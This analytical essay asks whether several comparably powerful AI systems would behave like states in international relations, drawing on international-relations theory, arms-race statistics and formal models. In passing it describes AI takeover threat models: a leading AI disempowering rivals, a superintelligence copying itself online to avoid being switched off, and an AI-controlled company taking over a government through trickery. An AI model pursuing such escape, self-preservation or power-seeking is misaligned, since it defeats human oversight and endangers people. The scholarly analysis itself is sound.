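# Would a world of many comparably powerful AI systems resemble international relations?

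## The question and the conditions it depends on

States have no government above them. They sign treaties, but no authority can force a great power to keep one, so each state ultimately looks after itself by arming, bargaining, seeking allies and sometimes fighting. Researchers who study advanced AI have asked whether powerful AI systems would be in the same position if there were several of them rather than one.

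Suppose that five AI systems, built in different places and about equally able, design most of the world's new technology and run most of its computing. One promises another that it will stop developing a certain cyberweapon in exchange for a tenth of the other's chips. It takes the chips and secretly continues the work. Between two firms in one country this would lead to a lawsuit, but no court has power over both of these systems, and a body able to enforce the contract would have to be stronger than either of them. The cheated system can retaliate, look for partners or accept the loss. It could also have foreseen this and refused the deal, even though an honest exchange would have left both sides better off.

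It is unclear whether the world will ever contain many comparably powerful AI systems, or whether such systems would behave as states do. Both answers depend on a few terms that writers use differently.

### Terms

*Transformative AI* is the broadest of these terms. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines the AI by its effects and leaves open how many systems there are and whether any of them has its own aims. So Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term both to unified systems that act as agents and to collections of specialised tools that assist people.

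In the study of international relations, *anarchy* means that no authority above the parties can enforce rules on them. It does not imply disorder. Norway and Sweden, for example, have long lived peacefully in anarchy in this sense.

A *multipolar* world has several parties of comparable power, none able to dominate the rest. Scholars of international relations define the term more strictly than writers on AI do. In their usual scheme, as described in the Munich Security Conference's 2025 report, a system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with more than two, usually at least four or five, is multipolar. Writers on AI tend to call anything multipolar that is not unipolar, so a world split between one American and one Chinese AI system would qualify. The entry *Multipolar Scenarios* on the forum LessWrong is looser still. It requires only that no single AI or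 agent take over the world, which would include a world of a thousand weak systems under ordinary governments. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), comes closer to what a comparison with states needs, because it requires that the systems have different goals, that each hold only part of the power in the world, and that none be able to destroy or control the others.

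The comparison with states requires both multipolarity and anarchy, and either can exist without the other. Two equally strong companies under the same courts are multipolar without anarchy, while there is anarchy but no multipolarity when a single dominant power has weak neighbours and nobody to restrain it.

A *singleton* is the opposite of anarchy. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) that nobody could stop. A singleton may contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal state does,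 so we cannot tell whether a world has a singleton by counting its AI systems.

The last term, *decisive strategic advantage*, is also Bostrom's and means a lead large enough to let one party dominate all the others if it chooses. A party could have this advantage without using it to form a singleton, and a singleton could also form by agreement among equals. Having the best weapon does not guarantee control of the world. Wu gives the example of the United States, which did not gain such control even though it had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union did.

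### Three kinds of party

"Many powerful AI systems" can mean states that have AI, companies that build it, or AI systems that pursue their own goals. The answer can differ for each, but people often use arguments about one to draw conclusions about another.

The United States and China illustrate the version in which the powers are states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the chips that train and run AI models, at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. The two are far from equal on that measure, but both have nuclear weapons, and a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power can still be far too dangerous to invade. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either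 country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, though they think either might run the risk if a rival were visibly about to gain a decisive advantage. Relations between these powers are already international relations, so the question left to argue is whether AI would end the anarchy between them.

Unlike states, companies are already subject to a higher authority. If one Californian AI company breaks a contract with another, the other can sue, and if it sabotages the other's data centre, people can go to prison. Companies may still believe that they are competing for a permanent lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the makers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent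 cycles". But under a working legal system, that contest looks more like a market that may end in monopoly than like the Cold War. It would start to resemble relations between states if the companies were subject to rival governments, or if a company's systems became too powerful for its own government to restrain.

Survival works differently for AI systems that act for themselves than it does for states. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, considers strategic, power-seeking systems that are already at large and pursuing their own goals. It models conflict between them on cybersecurity, so that one successful attack could destroy a system completely and one successful defence could protect it against every later attack. A defeated country, by contrast, usually keeps its people and land, and often a resistance. But software can copy itself, and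 Rendall and colleagues expect that a superintelligent system could spread copies through the internet to avoid being switched off, which no country can do. An AI system might therefore be much easier or much harder to eliminate than a state, and we cannot tell which from the history of states.

One version can also turn into another. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a government races to build superintelligence and loses control of it, the AI "might itself become the hierarch". A rivalry between two states would then end with the AI as ruler instead of either state.

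### Where the question comes from

Bostrom's 2005 note, which wrote up remarks he first published in 2002, was mainly about whether a civilisation can solve problems that need everybody's cooperation, rather than about rival AI systems. The first such problem he listed was dangerous arms races. He held that these problems may be unsolvable where many independent agencies exist at the top level, a condition that students of international relations call anarchy. He also saw a risk in the remedy, a singleton, which is a single agency at the top level. If it went bad, nothing outside it would be left to correct it, whereas states can overtake a bad state, invade it or take in its emigrants.

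He himself thought that Earth-originating intelligent life would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He pointed partly to a historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organisations. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the trend could stop at several large units, and empires broke up and the number of states multiplied in the same century that the United Nations was founded. He also argued, more specifically, that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop others from catching up, and that better surveillance could make its rule last. He allowed that wider use of cryptography might have the opposite effect.

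Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought these ideas to a wide readership, has a chapter on each of the two possibilities, "Decisive Strategic Advantage" and "Multipolar Scenarios". Much of the discussion that followed concentrated on the single winner. Wu complained in 2022 that academics had paid less attention to competition among several systems.

Clifton's agenda, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflict involving AI, did the most to bring theories of war into the subject. It adopted the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational parties sometimes fight although fighting harms them both, which also underlies the Center's models of bargaining. Clifton expected machine intelligence to change the parties' ability to make credible commitments, to modify themselves or create successors,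 and to model one another, all of which theories about states can usually treat as roughly fixed. He also thought it too quick to conclude that a world with one dominant power is safest. Such a world has less room for conflict, but scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safe.

### Five conditions

For a world of many AI systems to work as the world of states does, five things would have to be true of it.

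1. No party gains a decisive lead. If one does, the rest live on its terms, and how they would have dealt with each other as equals no longer matters much.

2. Each party can deter attack. Equality does not guarantee this, since two equal systems might each be able to wipe out the other by moving first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of assurances that hardware could support, treats the two matters separately: states might want a guarantee that AI development will leave the balance of power among them much as it is, or a guarantee that it will not undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent even if the balance shifts.

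3. The parties' aims conflict, and they are uncertain about one another. Parties that want the same outcome have little to fight over. Parties that agree on who would win can at least look for terms that reflect it. Uncertainty should be easy to come by, because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and each side may expect to win.

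4. No party can bind itself to a promise. This is what spoiled the exchange of chips for disarmament. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that AI systems would have the same trouble unless their designers gave them a basic drive to keep bargains: once the weaker system has made its concessions, the stronger one still gains by attacking. If a system could prove that it would keep its word, the parties could do without a court.

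5. The parties remain separate. States seldom dissolve themselves into one another. AI systems might do so more readily, or might all adopt the kind of self-enforcing code that Bostrom counted as a singleton.

The outcome depends on which condition fails. If one party gained a decisive lead, or the parties merged, there would no longer be many comparable powers. If they could make binding promises or had compatible aims, there would still be many parties, but their relations would be closer to the peace inside a well-run country. If deterrence failed, the world would probably become more violent at first and later have fewer powers, since parties that cannot protect themselves tend not to last.

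Which conditions are in doubt also depends on the kind of party. Companies under one legal system can already bind themselves, because courts enforce their contracts. For nuclear-armed states, the doubt is mainly about decisive leads and deterrence. All five conditions are in doubt for AI systems acting on their own behalf.

### Who expects what

Amadori and colleagues use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that one party wins, and they find it in the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, of Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Wu argues that nobody can rule out lasting rivalry among equals, because a leader needs time to turn a breakthrough into power while its rivals need only enough strength to resist. Bostrom described one way the AI systems could combine, in which advanced agents come to share the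 same values and so form a singleton without a conqueror. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* is motivated by the hope that a stable plural order will form. The essay argues for taking decentralised futures seriously but does not insist that they are likelier or better.

People do not always expect the outcome they want. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that a world with several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than a world with one, but the parameter values they provisionally favour for their model make a single winner likely.

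Some people doubt the premise. Amadori and colleagues group them under a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much of the work people now do, but will not produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others or overturn the existing geopolitical order. If this view is right, states will remain the parties that matter, and AI will be one more thing they compete over.

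## How states behave without a common authority

Scholars of international relations disagree about how states behave, but they agree fairly well on the basic problem, which is that a state can frighten its neighbours without meaning them any harm.

### The security dilemma

In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Householders can bar their windows without threatening their neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet too, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any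 nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British were right that the German fleet was aimed at them, but that they overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not notice it. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the treaty founding NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any country that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. A government that reasons this way will take every protest against its weapons as proof of bad intentions. Leaders can also make the opposite mistake. In Jervis's view, the British, thinking of how the First World War had started, treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate, and their policy helped to destroy Europe.

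### When mutual restraint lasts

Jervis used two games to work out when states can escape the dilemma. In each, two sides choose whether to hold back or arm. The table ranks the four outcomes for one side, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 4 | 3 |
| This side arms, the other holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both sides arm | 2 | 2 |
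| This side holds back, the other arms | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them cooperate, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Both sides like mutual restraint best, so neither has a reason to break it as long as it trusts the other. How much trust it needs depends on how bad it would be to trust wrongly. If we treat the ranks as amounts, and *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If being betrayed is much worse, say −5 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed seven-eighths. Two sides that both want peace may then arm because each is only 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back.

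Officials sometimes reason in these terms. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but not if neither did, and concluded in favour of building.

The prisoner's dilemma is harsher, because arming gives a side a better result whatever the other does: 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if it arms. If they play once, both sides arm and get 2 each, though they could have had 3. Repetition can change this. Suppose each side holds back until the other arms, then arms for good, and each round is followed by another with probability *d*. A side that holds back gets 3 a round. A side that arms gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, so holding back is the better choice if *d* is at least one half. If a side can arm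 secretly for five rounds before the other notices, *d* must be at least 0.87. Inspection helps because it exposes secret arming sooner. Jervis saw a similar advantage in breaking one large transaction into many small ones, because each side then finds out early whether the other is cheating and loses little if it is.

But the calculation holds only if the victim can still punish the cheat. If one betrayal left the victim permanently helpless, the cheat would collect 4 in every later round, and repetition would not deter cheating. States are rarely this vulnerable, which Jervis thought was one of the main reasons relations between them are not worse. They are much harder to destroy than people. As Adam Smith told a friend who feared for England, "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". Some states can be more relaxed than others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what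 an aggressor intended because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and felt it had to interfere in their politics before trouble spread. AI systems that a single intrusion could wipe out, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, would be worse placed than Austria, while systems with many hidden copies would be more like Britain.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is mild when defending is easier than attacking and each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without scaring anyone. Software that finds security flaws doesn't meet the second condition, since it is equally useful for repairing flaws and for exploiting them.

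The problem also remains when war would be so destructive that both sides would rather give in than fight. Each can still try to win by convincing the other that it will never back down, a situation game theorists call Chicken.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy. Governments have more than two options, and they can talk and watch each other between moves. Still, they have seldom agreed on general limits on arms. Coe and Dalton (2023) give only two international efforts to limit arming comprehensively, one among the major powers between the world wars and one between the superpowers at the beginning of the Cold War.

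### Theories of anarchy

Realists think that anarchy itself produces rivalry. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), argued that states with very different governments end up acting alike, because those that neglect their defence suffer for it and the rest learn from their example. He expected states to arm or ally against whichever power grew too strong, but he thought they want above all to survive, so a state that feels safe may stop seeking more power. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), thought that stopping is never safe for a great power. It cannot know what its neighbours will want in twenty years, and they will always have some means of attacking it, so its best protection is to become by far the strongest power in its region.

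Waltz's argument depends on a process that took several centuries, in which many careless states disappeared or learned from those that did. If five AI systems appeared within a few years of each other, they might have no such history to shape them, and what their designers built into them would matter more than Waltz's theory allows. They could still learn caution from the history of states, which they will have read.

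Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane accepted that there is no world government but were more hopeful that states could cooperate. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes two tournaments in which Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. One of the simplest entries, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains how international institutions help even though they cannot force anyone to obey. They make it easier to negotiate and to see who is cheating, and they link issues, so that a state that cheats on one agreement risks losing the next. Joseph Grieco, a realist, objected that a state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its rival gains more, because the rival could turn the extra gain into military power. That objection seems particularly strong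 for AI systems, which could use extra computing power to improve themselves.

Alexander Wendt went further in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), arguing that states learn from their dealings with each other whether to treat one another as enemies, rivals or friends, and that the absence of a government does not determine this. Their expectations then tend to be self-fulfilling. In his well-known example, a handful of North Korean nuclear weapons worries the United States more than hundreds of British ones. Jervis similarly notes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed. A realist can reply that their shared fear of Germany is enough to explain their friendship. But a common enemy explains much less well why Canada does not fear an American invasion enough to prepare seriously for one, although the United States has been able to mount one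 for more than a century.

### Two powers or many

Scholars have also argued since the 1960s about how many great powers are safest. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, favoured more. Five powers form ten pairs, where two form only one, so each of the five must divide its attention among four others. Deutsch and Singer thought that a quarrel rarely becomes a war unless it takes up a good deal of both sides' attention. They also argued that when there are only two powers, each must assume that all of the other's new weapons are meant for it, whereas each of five can assume that some of a rival's weapons are meant for somebody else. But they thought that even a balance-of-power system with many members would tend to destroy itself in the long run.

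The argument depends on attention being scarce, which may not be true of AI systems. A government has one cabinet and a limited number of senior diplomats. A system that can run thousands of copies of itself could assign some to watch each rival closely.

Waltz replied in the same year, in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, that a world with two powers is safer than one with several. Each of the two knows who its main opponent is and watches it constantly. Each can answer a threat by building up its own strength, so it depends little on allies and loses little if a small one defects. With several powers there are more pairs that might fight and more chances to misjudge who will side with whom.

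Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, explained how alliances among several powers can go wrong in opposite ways. In 1914, alliances pulled one power after another into war. Austria-Hungary went to war with Serbia, Russia supported Serbia, Germany joined because it needed Austria-Hungary as an ally, and France joined because it needed Russia. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Hitler, and for years nobody did. Christensen and Snyder attributed the difference to what leaders believed about warfare. Leaders in 1914 expected attackers to win quickly, so they could not risk letting an ally fall, while leaders in the 1930s expected defence to hold, which made it seem safe to wait.

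History does not settle the dispute. Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), which argues that the United States should accept a multipolar world, points out that there have been few other kinds of system to compare with multipolar ones. Scholars also disagree about how to classify past systems, and three analyses put the world of 1919 in three different categories. Waltz's best case is the Cold War, which ended without a direct war between the superpowers, but both had nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell how much of the peace was due to bipolarity. The Stimson Center also counts the eighteenth-century rivalry between Britain and France as bipolar. If that is right, Waltz's case is much weaker, because those two countries fought each other repeatedly.

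The evidence in favor of many powers is no better. The Stimson Center cites the settlement of 1815 as an example of a peaceful multipolar order that lasted almost a century, but great powers fought at least five wars with each other in that time. Its argument against Mearsheimer is stronger. He predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to violent rivalry after the Cold War, and the continent has not had the general conflict he described, even counting the war in Ukraine. However, he had assumed that American troops would go home, and they stayed.

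Nuclear weapons also complicate the theory. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) describes a disagreement between traditional theorists, who expected a balance among many powers to be more stable than one between two, and arms-control theorists, who thought each additional independent nuclear power made the world less stable. AI systems armed well enough to destroy one another would raise the same disagreement. Deutsch and Singer's preference for more powers would be hard to defend if each new one brought another chance of a catastrophic accident.

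### Arms races and wars in the data

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tested whether arms races lead to war in serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a curve to each side's military spending to see how fast it was arming, and combined the results into an index. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

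Critics soon pointed out that the index could be high when only one side was arming, and that Wallace got most of his positive cases by splitting each world war into many pairs of countries. In a reply to Wallace, Diehl (1983) examined disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970. He found that 3 of the 13 disputes preceded by an arms race became wars (23 per cent), compared with 9 of the 73 others (12 per cent). That difference could easily be chance in so small a sample.

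Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested the link between arms races and war using different measures of arms races and different sets of disputes, and found it positive and significant each time. In one version, with 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 per cent). The risk of war was therefore roughly three times as high after an arms race, but three-quarters of the disputes that followed one still ended without war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

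Even this may overstate the effect of arms races. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research into whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, states arm because they already expect a war that would have happened anyway. The samples also include only disputes, so they leave out any arms race that never led to one.

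Great powers have fought each other too rarely to support firm statistical conclusions. Between 1815 and 1945 they fought seven wars, leaving aside border clashes and interventions in civil wars: the Crimean War, France's war with Austria in 1859, the Austro-Prussian, Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, and the two world wars. Since 1945 the only candidate is the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other until 1953. If such wars still occurred at random at the earlier rate of one every 18 or 19 years, the chance of none in a given 73-year period would be about 2 per cent. Something has probably changed, but this calculation overstates the evidence because we chose the period after seeing that it was peaceful. Europe's great powers had also gone 43 years without fighting one another when war broke out in 1914.

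### The decline of conquest

The way states conquer territory has also changed since 1945. Using new data, Altman (2020) found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* that attempts to conquer entire states had declined, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and hopes the owner will not fight. According to The National Interest, Altman's earlier research covered 84 such seizures over about a century, 28 of which met with immediate retaliation. His book *Taking Territory* finds the same shift in a larger set of 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to Dartmouth's Dickey Center.

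Many scholars attribute the decline of conquest to a norm against taking territory by force. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) does so, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that the norm is crumbling and that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land. Altman doubts the norm had much effect. If it had, small seizures should have declined along with large ones, and they did not. He thinks conquest declined because states became more reluctant to risk war. *International Responses to Territorial Conquest* (2009) adds that other countries openly accepted conquests about as often as they condemned them, so a would-be conqueror had little reason to fear their disapproval.

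*Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) challenges the idea that such limits began in 1945. European empires respected one another's colonial boundaries in the nineteenth century and did not fight each other over colonies between 1815 and 1914, while denying that the people who lived there had any sovereignty. Strong parties can evidently keep rules among themselves that protect no one else.

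### What kept the peace after 1945

Nuclear deterrence is the explanation for peace between states that applies most easily to states with AI, because those states will still have nuclear weapons. Deterrence would fail if AI allowed one side to find and destroy the other's arsenal. AI systems acting for themselves would need some equivalent threat to deter each other.

Trade is a weaker explanation for peace, even among states. Close economic ties did not prevent the First World War, and the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second. Jervis concluded that the gains from trade are rarely, if ever, enough to prevent war for countries with large and varied economies. Trade might restrain AI systems even less. A conqueror who takes a modern city still needs its people to cooperate, but an AI system that captured a rival's data centre could perhaps wipe the machines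 and run itself on them.

Norms work partly because people care about them. *Contemplating Conquest*, by Cavari, Efrat and Yair, reports a survey experiment run in Israel after the country seized Syrian territory in December 2024. Respondents were more supportive of military control alone than of settling or annexing the land. A government has to take account of such opinions, and so, to some extent, does a company. An AI system pursuing its own goals would have no voters, and norms would restrain it only if its designers had built it to respect them or if other systems punished violations.

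Some people credit the peace since 1945 to the United States, which they think was strong enough to suppress conflicts before they grew. A multipolar world by definition has no party that strong, so if they are right, this period is poor evidence about how several equally powerful AI systems would behave. Companies are the exception, since their own governments could suppress conflicts between them.

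France and Germany had no authority above them that could stop them from going to war in 1914. They have none today, yet hardly anyone expects them to fight. Anarchy, the absence of a common authority, cannot explain this difference because it was present in both periods. Since international relations include both outcomes, comparing AI systems to states predicts little about how the systems would behave until we know more about them, beginning with how far ahead of the others one could get.

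## How large a lead would give one party control

A lead is useful only until the other parties can protect themselves. An AI system one month ahead could take control if it needed only a week to disable its rival. A system two years ahead could still fail if its attack took three years to prepare and its rival could defend itself in a few weeks.

### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model around these lengths of time. Two AI systems each go through a "takeoff", which begins when the system comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader's takeoff begins first, and the *lag time* is the delay before the laggard's begins. The *attack time* is how long the leader needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival. The *defence time* is how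 long the laggard needs to make itself safe.

Count from the moment the leader's takeoff begins. Its attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The laggard's defence is ready after the lag time, the takeoff time and the defence time. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it drops out:

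attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose the laggard finishes its takeoff 4 months after the leader and then needs 1 month to build a defence. The leader has 5 months to act, regardless of how long takeoff itself lasts. If its attack takes 3 months, it wins before the laggard finishes takeoff. If its attack takes 6 months, the laggard's defence is in place a month before the attack is complete, and both survive.

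This is surprising, because people who write about AI argue a lot about takeoff speed. The result depends on both takeoffs being equally long. If the laggard could copy the leader's methods and finish its takeoff 3 months faster, the leader would have only 2 months of its lead left, and the 3-month attack would fail. Takeoff speed could also matter indirectly, since systems that come out of takeoff more capable would probably attack and defend faster.

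Nobody knows what these times would be, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also worked with probabilities. In one example the lag is about 60 days (if we take the units to be days), an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, and the leader is almost certain to win. In another the lag is about 15 days, an attack takes about 30 and a defence still takes 3, and the leader's chance of winning is 0.3 per cent. Both examples use the same formula, so the leader's chance depends almost entirely on the numbers put into it.

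They lean towards numbers that favour the leader, partly because research on cybersecurity suggests that attacking is easier than defending when neither side has invested much. Suppose, for example, that a system has ten flaws, the attacker and the defender each search for them at random, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. The attack works if the attacker finds a flaw that the defender missed. If each finds one flaw, the attack works nine times in ten. If each finds five, it works more than 99 per cent of the time, but if each finds all ten, it never works. AI that searches software very thoroughly might therefore help attackers at first and defenders in the end.

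### Letting either side attack

In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks and the laggard always defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each system choose whichever action it expects to serve its goals best. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving the laggard alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If a failed attack would bring retaliation such as a nuclear strike, and so is worth −100 to the leader, it will attack only if it thinks its chance is above 80 per cent.

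The laggard may also attack first. Its attack comes after the lag time plus the attack time, while the leader, if it chooses to defend, is safe after the defence time alone. The laggard therefore succeeds only if

attack time + lag time < defence time

If the laggard is 4 months behind and a defence takes 1 month to develop, the laggard cannot strike before the leader has a defence, however quickly it can develop an attack. With the same lag, if a defence took 8 months and an attack 3, the laggard could strike successfully after 7 months, but the leader could have struck after 3. The laggard can therefore win only if the leader holds back, and a laggard that spends its time on an attack has no defence if the leader strikes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the laggard to defend and the leader to attack in most cases.

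This changes if neither system knows which of them is ahead. With a 3-month attack and the lag and defence times above, a system that thinks it has an even chance of being the leader has at most an even chance of winning, and it could also be attacked by the other. Both therefore have more reason to defend. Having more rivals has a similar effect, because a system that wants sole control has to defeat all of them. With an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each of four rivals, it would have a 66 per cent chance of beating all four.

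The model leaves out a lot. Each attack either succeeds or fails completely, there is only one round, and neither system knows what the other has decided. A system with hidden copies, or a country with an army, might survive the first attack and fight back. The model also excludes bargaining, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the leader would keep a deal. But they allow that the leader might keep one if both systems had much to gain from trade, which would leave two powers instead of one.

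### How a constant lag becomes a growing gap

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progressed gradually. He thought a country 30 years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could probably have taken over the world. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and he considered leads of that length reasonably common.

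He later found a serious mistake in this argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a project's lead in ideas can grow while its lead in months stays the same.

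The size of this effect is a matter of arithmetic. If capability doubles at a steady rate, and both projects follow the same path at different times, then

ratio of capabilities = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If a follower is 4 months behind the leader and capability doubles every 4 months, the leader is twice as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same 4-month lag makes the leader 16 times as capable.

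| Doubling time | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 16 times | 128 times |

But the lag may shrink. Kokotajlo compared progress that everyone shares to a strong wind that pushes both the leading car and the one behind it. Suppose the leader is 4 months ahead and twice as capable, and then published discoveries make both projects improve four times as fast from the same day. The leader is still only twice as capable, and the laggard now needs 1 month to reach the leader's present level. To become 16 times as capable as the laggard, the leader would have to accelerate using advantages that it doesn't share, so that the laggard accelerates only when it reaches the same point 4 months later.

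The leading project's share of the world's progress is crucial. Kokotajlo thought a project with only a small share would find it very hard to keep its lead. He thought that doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage. He thought the company, perhaps already under the control of its own AI systems, was more likely to take over the government through lobbying, activism and trickery than to fight the United States.

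Even a real 16-fold gap on some measure of AI would not make one party 16 times as powerful. Suppose one model scores 45 per cent on a test and another scores 90. The second gives twice as many right answers, while the first makes five and a half times as many mistakes, and neither figure predicts how a fight between them would end. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a formula from the economics of conflict that could replace their all-or-nothing outcomes. If the two sides use amounts *a* and *b* of computing power in the conflict, the first side wins with probability *a*^m ÷ (*a*^m + *b*^m), where *m* measures how much an advantage in resources matters. If *m* is 3, a side with twice the computing power wins 89 per cent of the time. If *m* is one half, a side with 16 times the computing power wins only 80 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured *m* for conflicts between AI systems.

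### Whether one country could outgrow the others

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, describes how. Ordinary economic growth is roughly exponential, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays the same. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can invest its output in building more of them, which produce more output, and its growth rate rises as its economy gets bigger.

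Davidson illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1. When *kt* is 0.25, their outputs are 4 and 1.33, a ratio of three to one. When *kt* is 0.4, they are 10 and 1.67, a ratio of six to one. The smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, a fixed time behind. The equation cannot hold for long, since the larger country's output would be infinite at *kt* = 0.5, but one country could end up with nearly everything even if growth followed the equation only for a while.

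Trade makes this harder. The United States has about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other countries traded among themselves, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise from 25 to about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

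No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept the losses from cutting itself off, because an economy that doubled every year, or even every week, would soon make them up. He gives more weight to the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether either would make that effort. American companies would want to sell abroad, and many Americans would object to making fellow democracies poorer in order to dominate them.

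If one country got far ahead, the others could still catch up once it ran out of new technology to discover. The leader might make its position permanent by taking control of resources in space, where far more energy is available, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

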